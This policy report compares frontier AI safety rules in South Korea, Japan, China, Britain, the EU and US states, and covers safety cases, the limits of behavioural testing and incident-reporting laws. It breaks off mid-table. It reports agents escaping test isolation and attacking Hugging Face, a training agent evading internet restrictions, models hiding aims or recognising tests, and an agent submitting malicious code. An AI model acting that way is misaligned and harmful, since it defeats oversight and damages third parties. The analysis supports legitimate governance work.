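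South Korea's safety duties for frontier models start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights to be covered. These extra conditions give a developer more room to argue that its model is exempt than the EU's presumption of systemic risk does. It could claim, for example, that a year-old model is no longer state of the art, even though the model would be just as useful to a hacker as it was at launch.

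A developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises the ministry's draft safety notice, which explains how to meet these duties. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that large foreign companies such as these two must appoint a local representative. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the representative submits the safety results on the company's behalf. These duties give the ministry a right to information, but do not require a developer to submit the model itself or to wait for approval before releasing it.

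Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials described the country's legal safety duties for frontier AI as the first in the world. The EU's equivalent duties had already applied for more than five months.

### Who can investigate, and what a refusal costs

The minister holds the enforcement powers. If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand materials and send officials to the company's premises. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the minister as responsible for both enforcing the act and operating the safety institute, so the two functions are legally separate but the same person oversees both. This makes it easy for the institute's experts to help with an investigation, but it also means that companies have to take Kim's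 promise of collaboration partly on trust.

South Korea can fine companies for refusing an inspection or defying a corrective order, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won (Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*), or roughly $20,000. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large American developer would owe that much after two days of failing to register. A frontier developer that wanted to keep its safety tests secret could easily afford the South Korean fine, though openly refusing an inspection might cost it much more in lost business with the South Korean government.

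For now, even that penalty is mostly theoretical, because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that companies also asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused and kept the decree largely as drafted. The safety duties have therefore applied since January 2026, but companies face few consequences for ignoring them.

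The US government's International Trade Administration says that during the grace period in 2026, the ministry will generally defer fact-finding investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. A frontier developer is therefore unlikely to face compelled access under the act that year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The grace period could end in January 2027 at the earliest, but the IAPP expects it to last several years.

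Critics disagree about what the legislature should do next. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, asked for narrower definitions and less "blunt" regulatory triggers. The first amendments, which the legislature passed in December 2025, instead reorganised the national AI strategy council, supported specialist staff and promoted public-sector use of AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), which gives 21 July 2026 as the date the remaining provisions are due to take effect. The act's powers over frontier developers probably won't be seriously tested until the grace period ends.

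### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament approved its AI promotion law on 28 May 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*), and the last provisions came into force on 1 September (OECD). The law aims to increase AI research and use. Most of its provisions address national and local government, though the Japanese government expects it to apply to foreign companies too (Chambers, *AI Regulation in Japan*).

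Article 7 is worded more strictly than the rest of the law. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), businesses that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and other research institutes need only "endeavor" to do so. The law does not specify what cooperation involves, and it contains no penalties. It also sets no compute threshold and no duty to test a model, report an incident or announce a release.

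Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyses cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. The prime minister chairs a new Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which includes every other cabinet minister. Under Article 25, the headquarters can ask public bodies for materials, opinions and explanations. It can also ask private companies to cooperate, but only when it finds this "particularly necessary".

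If a developer refused the headquarters' request to let government testers examine an unreleased model, officials could ask again or issue formal guidance. They might also publicise the refusal, since Article 16 lets the government provide information and take "other necessary measures", though it does not expressly mention naming companies. They could not fine the developer, search its offices or stop the release under this law. Other Japanese laws, such as those on personal data, carry penalties, but declining a safety test would not normally break them.

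Japanese ministries have long relied on informal guidance, which domestic companies often follow to stay on good terms with officials who also award contracts and subsidies. But Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company worse because it did not follow guidance. A foreign developer with little government business in Japan would have even less reason than a domestic company to follow it.

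Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, more than a year before the law passed. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency has its own founding statute, but the AI law does not mention the institute, so the government could move or close the institute without amending that law.

The headquarters can request materials from the agency, as it can from other public bodies, so ministers have a clear route to information the institute already holds. The institute depends on agreement for anything a developer has not shared, much as AISI does in Britain. The promotion law gives nobody the power to compel a frontier developer to provide access. A supplementary article requires the government to review the law in light of international trends and take further measures if necessary, which leaves room for binding rules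 later.

### China's checks before a public launch

China has no dedicated AI law (Conventus Law, *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), but its regulations give the state more control over launches than South Korea's or Japan's statutes. Interim measures from 2023 cover generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes most chatbots for the general public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

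The process is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because the authorities must accept the filing before a provider opens its service. The provider has to submit an assessment report, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which reproduces the technical rules of 2024. Applicants usually add their test questions, list of blocked keywords, rules for labelling training data and user agreement. The regulator's provincial office examines the application before passing it to the national office.

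In China, the developer first tests the model itself or hires an outside evaluator, and officials can then run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had required ByteDance, Alibaba and two start-ups, Moonshot and 01.AI, to undergo a review in which officials put batches of questions to their models. If the report is correct, those developers had to give the state access to their models, although the article described officials questioning the models rather than inspecting their weights.

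### What the Chinese tests cover

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests in detail since 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. A commercial catalogue's entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. However, the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, so a developer that ignored it would have trouble showing that its service was ready. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

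The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first contains eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. To test for these risks, the developer needs four collections of material:

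| Collection | Minimum size | What it covers | Minimum updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | The first two groups of risks | Weekly |
| General test questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | The first two groups of risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and gender, age and health | Monthly |

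The last collection stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The model has to discuss Chinese history, for example, without giving answers that the authorities prohibit.

At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. If a tester asked all 2,000 general questions, a model could give 200 unsafe answers and still meet that threshold. A developer has to include only 50 questions about promoting terrorism or extremism, so failing all of them would lower the score on the full 2,000 by only 2.5 percentage points. An average may be adequate for offensive content, where each bad answer does limited harm, but it is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a single correct answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could matter more than thousands of harmless answers.

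The tests also measure something different from what AISI or CAISI tests for. The standard requires testing the model's output before any external filter changes it, which is stricter than testing only the finished product. But it does not require a copy of the model that the developer never trained to refuse, and it includes no test of whether an AI agent can break into a network, deceive its operators or copy itself.

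China's earlier technical rules required providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or replicate itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no equivalent requirement, though it does cover more than content. It requires developers to check their models for backdoors and to keep training systems separate from those that serve customers.

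The Chinese rules also cover problems that the American frontier bills largely leave to other laws. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* notes that many of the risks in the earlier version, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are widely recognised abroad, while the rules on political and historical questions reflect Chinese censorship. The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

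The filing duty applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company could use a powerful unreleased model for its own research without filing it. The standard also leaves the developer to reassess a model after a major update, whereas the Gottheimer bill would send a substantially modified model back to the government.

### The role of China's safety bodies

China's closest counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. This network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies mainly represents China in international discussions about AI safety. It does not approve filings and has no power to demand a model. Its members can still influence the tests through their other work. Tsinghua University, for instance, helped draft the 2025 standard.

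The more influential body inside China is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which administers that standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration has used the committee's technical work to keep its influence over AI without rushing to issue new binding laws. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is voluntary. If the authorities wanted to make tests for those dangers compulsory, they could start by adding the tests to the standard that developers already use for filing.

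## Safety cases and published frameworks as legal duties

China's filing rules set a pass mark for developers. Most Western laws and bills rely more on documents that developers write about their own work, and those documents differ in how much the developer has to prove.

A frontier AI framework sets out which dangers a developer plans to look for in any model, what results would trigger stronger safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A test report gives the results for a particular model. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the results support a conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases could be useful in both companies' self-regulation and government regulation.

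Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model's hacking skills, and a new model solves 12 of 40 tasks. If the developer publishes that figure, it has kept its promise, but outsiders can't tell whether 12 is a good result. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why the 40 tasks resemble real attacks, why a model that solves 12 of them is safe to sell, and what evidence would change its mind.

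Frontier laws have so far mostly required frameworks and reports, though the EU's model report comes close to a safety case.

### How developers' frameworks score

Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined them later, and twelve companies have published one.

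Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each framework on all of them, supporting every score with quotations. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

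A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could triple their scores this way. The gap between the median score and this best combination was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and the best combination 75%. For risk analysis, even the best combination reached only 39%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development.

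These scores measure written commitments, so a company gets no credit for good practice it hasn't written down and full credit for a promise it later breaks. SaferAI's researchers also developed the ideal framework behind the criteria, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. The scores date from 2025, before OpenAI published its latest framework.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. For its summer 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic again ranked highest, with a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

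Vague wording matters more once a framework has legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can break a promise to pause training when a model passes a stated test score, but it can't break a statement that it "may consider" pausing. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, unless officials also set minimum standards, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

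### The offshore precedent

British offshore oil law goes much further. On 6 July 1988, fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, according to Barrell (1992). His central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should write a safety case and submit it for acceptance to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, according to HSE guidance. Cullen also wanted a single body to regulate offshore safety. Until then, the Department of Energy had both promoted North Sea oil production and policed its safety.

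The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best and remains responsible for it. According to HSE, the operator must show that it has adequate systems for managing safety, and that its precautions reduce the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means an operator must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to include the cheap filter that the FRONTIER Act's test would let it leave out.

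HSE originally decided alone whether to accept each safety case. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, it now decides jointly with the Secretary of State. Operating an installation without an accepted safety case is a crime. Once its case is accepted, the operator must follow the procedures described in it and submit a revised version before making a material change.

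The operator must also arrange for independent experts to check its safety-critical equipment. Those experts have no duties of their own under the safety case rules, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, so the operator can't blame them for a poor check.

The government phased in these rules from 31 May 1993, and operators submitted all but one of 215 safety cases on time, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. HSE then had until 30 November 1995 to assess them while existing platforms kept running. No accident in British waters has since killed as many offshore workers as Piper Alpha did, though better equipment and the industry's memory of that disaster probably helped too.

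### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared between 2001 and 2005 with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise to document what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He suggested calling it a "risk case" instead, and wanted the documents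 to be shorter, easier to use and written by people who worked with the equipment.

An AI company's safety team faces similar pressure if it starts writing the safety case after executives have chosen a launch date. Its easiest course is to collect the favourable results and explain away the rest. An outside reviewer may not help much if the company pays the reviewer and supplies all the evidence, as the Nimrod's independent adviser showed. A better safeguard is to give someone the same data and the job of arguing that the model is dangerous, and to make the developer answer their objections in the safety case.

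### A worked example: help with a cyberattack

Suppose a developer wants to release a mid-sized model and claims that it cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. The claim needs a definition before anyone can check it. The developer defines "serious help" as raising the success rate of moderately skilled attackers by more than five percentage points, compared with what they could achieve using existing tools. It then supports its top claim with five narrower ones:

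| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every important kind of help | Records of past attacks and interviews with security experts | Attackers find a use that nobody listed |
| The test tasks are no harder than a real attack | Experts compare the tasks with recorded break-ins | The tasks omit easier work that still helps, such as writing convincing emails |
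| The model fails the tasks even when testers try hard to make it succeed | A copy without safeguards, with good hacking tools and extra training, solves 1 of 40 | The testers lack skill, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| People do no better with the model than without it | In a trial, 9 of 60 people succeed with the model and 8 of 60 without it | The trial is too small to detect a real difference |
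| The first four claims stay true after release | The developer repeats the tests after each update and monitors use | Customers connect the model to much better tools |

This argument fails because the human trial was too small. The success rates were 15% with the model and 13.3% without, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. But with 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +14 points. These results could come from a model that gives no help or from one that doubles the attackers' success rate. To rule out an increase of more than five points, the developer would need about 840 people in each group, assuming the same success rates.

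Because the safety case commits the developer to a limit of five points, a reviewer can calculate that the trial's result, nine successes against eight, doesn't support that limit. The same result would look reassuring in an ordinary test report.

A developer couldn't make this argument for the most capable models. AISI's assessment of Mythos in spring 2026 makes it hard to claim that such a model would be little help to an attacker. Stelling and colleagues distinguish such "inability" arguments from "control" arguments, in which the developer accepts that the model has a dangerous ability but claims that its safeguards prevent harm. For Mythos, Anthropic would have to make a control argument by showing that its filters and customer checks stop attackers. A developer that publishes its model's weights largely can't use this kind of argument.

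### AISI's research and OpenAI's proposal

The example loosely follows a template that AISI researchers published with outside colleagues in November 2024. They started with ways a model might cause harm, chose test tasks to represent each one, and specified how to run the tests and what conclusions the results would support.

AISI has since worked on harder cases. In January 2025 its researchers and Redwood Research, a non-profit, sketched a control argument for an AI agent that might try to steal data from the company using it. The evidence would come from an exercise in which one team makes a model attack the safeguards as effectively as possible while another tries to stop it. A May 2025 sketch covered alignment arguments, in which the developer claims that a model is unlikely to attempt harm in the first place. It relied on a training method in which AI systems debate each other, and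 left several necessary conditions as open research problems. AISI therefore has a reasonable method for arguing that a weak model is safe, but no complete method for a very capable model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI specialists have borrowed the term "safety case" too loosely. It criticises how alignment researchers use safety cases and draws instead on the experience of older safety-critical industries.

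OpenAI took up the idea shortly after an agent in one of its training runs got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should need "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI would ideally like the documentation to be a full safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star".

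OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, track whether models recognise tests, and stop a run automatically before a dangerous action causes harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. Developers should also record dissenting views under the guidelines, which would address part of the Nimrod problem.

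Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer could complete the list and still miss a danger that isn't on it.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore writes and accepts its own safety cases, whereas an oil company has to persuade a regulator to accept its safety case.

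OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules, in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should prove their safeguards at each new level of capability, but they left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, so a regulator would need a common way to measure it.

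### What behavioural tests cannot show

Most evidence in an AI safety case comes from giving a model tasks and watching what it does. Such tests are good evidence that a model has an ability, but much weaker evidence that it has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals its aims during a test behaves exactly like one that has none. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that better tests of the same kind can't solve this problem.

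Rare behaviour is also difficult to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a useful approximation:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs without a failure

A thousand clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If customers started 100,000 runs a day, there could be up to 300 failures daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. In AISI's July tests, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, but even if all five had the same true rate, it could have been nearly 7%.

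The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In a 2025 experiment, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training cut the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to reason that it was in a test, and that reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

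Sometimes the tests miss the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's staff found "novel failures not captured" by its existing evaluations when they used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

Linear probes, which are simple statistical tests for patterns in a model's internal activity, may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But probes are hard to use if deception is rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 100 would be deceptive.

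Outside testers also need access to the model's weights and internal activity to use probes. Seth and Sankarapu found that independent testers generally lacked this access, though the EU's 2026 implementing regulation now lets the European Commission demand it.

Apollo is trying to combine several kinds of evidence in a four-month study inside OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims the study will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the tests missed a hidden aim, the training records or monitors might still reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is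 unfavourable.

The best argument for requiring safety cases despite these problems is that developers will release models anyway, and without a safety case the public has only the company's word that a model is safe. A safety case lets a regulator see which claims have good evidence and which rest on an assumption, and ask for tighter containment where the evidence is weak. Even Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrow claims, such as how well a model performs a particular task. The danger is that officials accept a well-written case and everyone then treats the model as proven safe. A law could reduce that risk by forbidding developers from relying on behavioural tests alone when they claim that a model has no hidden aims.

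### Choices for legislators

A law should specify who receives the safety case, because the recipient needs the skill to find its flaws and the authority to respond. AISI has the skill but not the authority, and a new regulator might lack the skill at first, so under the Commons committee's plan developers could send the case to both.

Publishing the whole safety case would let independent researchers find mistakes, but it could also give attackers a list of the model's weaknesses. British offshore law doesn't require operators to publish their safety cases. A developer could reasonably withhold its test questions and the details of its safeguards, but it should publish its main claims, its limits for acceptable risk, a summary of its results and any serious dissent. The regulator should approve each omission, because a company that chooses its own redactions may remove the weakest part of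 the argument.

The hardest choice is whether a regulator must accept the safety case before a model is released. If developers only have to file a case, they can release a model with a bad one, but if they need formal acceptance, a slow regulator can keep a useful model off the market. HSE had two and a half years to clear its first safety cases, which is far longer than most frontier models stay current. Legislators could limit the burden by requiring acceptance only for models that reach a dangerous level of capability and by setting a deadline for the decision. Developers of other models could release them after filing a case.

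Legislators must also decide whether to require a safety case before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a developer might first submit a case that the training run itself is acceptably safe, and that regulators could eventually have to approve it. There is no finished model to test at that stage, so the case would have to rely on how the developer isolates the system, monitors it and stops it if something goes wrong. These precautions failed in the Hugging Face attack, and a regulator can inspect them before the model exists.

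## Duties to report AI incidents

An incident report to the authorities, unlike a safety case, describes something that has already gone wrong, often something the developer's tests missed. By early December 2026, California and the EU already required frontier developers to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and three bills in Congress would create a federal duty.

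### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois's SB 315, though the Daily Herald reported before the governor signed the bill that lawmakers had moved the date to 2028.

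Besides the FRONTIER Act, Congress is considering the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, 2026). Moran also co-sponsors Ted Lieu's shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also contains a reporting duty.

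| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Secretary | $2 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days from awareness | Homeland Security Secretary | $2 million a day |
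| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

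The Illinois deadline comes from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the penalty from the Daily Herald.

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

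The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would report these to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. California and New York also allow reports to a public safety agency or another appropriate authority.

Daily penalties greatly increase what a developer could owe for failing to report an incident on time. A developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under either of the other federal bills, but only $1 million in California. California and New York require every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to do so.

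When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A developer in California has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, but it could spend weeks deciding whether odd log entries amount to one. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would start when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, even if it had not finished investigating. New York uses the same test. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsor presented this test as an improvement on California's law.

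### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four triggers. The first two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which both states define much as the FRONTIER Act does. The fourth applies even without injury, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

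California requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, it could therefore have the model for a year before the developer had to tell the state.

The FRONTIER Act uses California's four triggers but drops the injury requirement from the first two. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the term could mean that an agent briefly ignored an instruction or that nobody could stop it.

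Moran's bill goes further and covers attempts and dangerous abilities as well as completed incidents. A developer would have to report a model that tried to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. It would also have to report an attempt to steal model weights that had a credible chance of success, and a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, or that had greatly accelerated AI research without being prompted to.

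Moran's bill is the only one of these measures with a general duty to report near misses, meaning likely serious incidents that only luck or someone outside the company prevented. In AISI's July tests, for instance, an agent's malicious code stayed out of a public software project only because the maintainer refused it. The AI developer's safeguards had not stopped the agent, so the bill would probably have required a report once AISI told the developer. Because nobody was hurt, California's law would have required a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer.

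| Event | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California and New York | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI system obtained them itself | No | Yes, under the Code, if the breach is serious |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside structured testing | Only if the deception trigger applies | Only if it causes another listed harm or a serious cyber breach |
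| Near miss prevented by luck | Only if it meets another trigger | Yes | Only if it meets another trigger | Only if the deception trigger applies | Only as background to a report of a real incident |
| Dangerous ability found in a test | No | Yes, if it meets the bill's risk tests | No | No | No |

The EU column combines two definitions. Article 3 of the AI Act requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft of weights with no further consequences falls outside the Act's definition.

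### Models that only the developer uses

The FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all cover incidents with unreleased models, and each requires the report to state whether the developer was using the model internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an Illinois report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, which is a modest amount of information to require in the first 72 hours.

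Moran's bill would also cover models before their release, but only if the Commerce Department had designated them. If officials did not know about a new model, its developer could argue that it was not yet covered. Commerce could avoid this by writing rules that automatically cover any model above a set level of capability.

The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower, since it covers only companies that offer the technology to others and meet its $500 million revenue test. If the revenue must come from a particular model, even a best-selling model would fall outside the law during its first calendar year, because it earned nothing the year before. Congress probably means revenue from all the company's AI products, but the wording should make that clear.

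Because incident reports come after something has happened, the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another reasonable schedule. California and New York have similar duties, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes one in Illinois. In California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York the state must agree to it.

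The summaries could give officials their first notice of a dangerous model that the developer does not plan to sell. But the FRONTIER Act does not specify what a summary must contain, and three months is a long gap between summaries. If cyber abilities kept doubling every four months, the rate AISI estimated in spring 2026, they would grow by about two-thirds in that time. The bill also leaves unclear whether "internal use" includes testing, which is when the model behind the Hugging Face attack caused harm.

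### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills in which they were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. The test combined GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already begun releasing, with a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

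If every rule had been in force and the time ran from 20 July, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Deadline | Who would have been told | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
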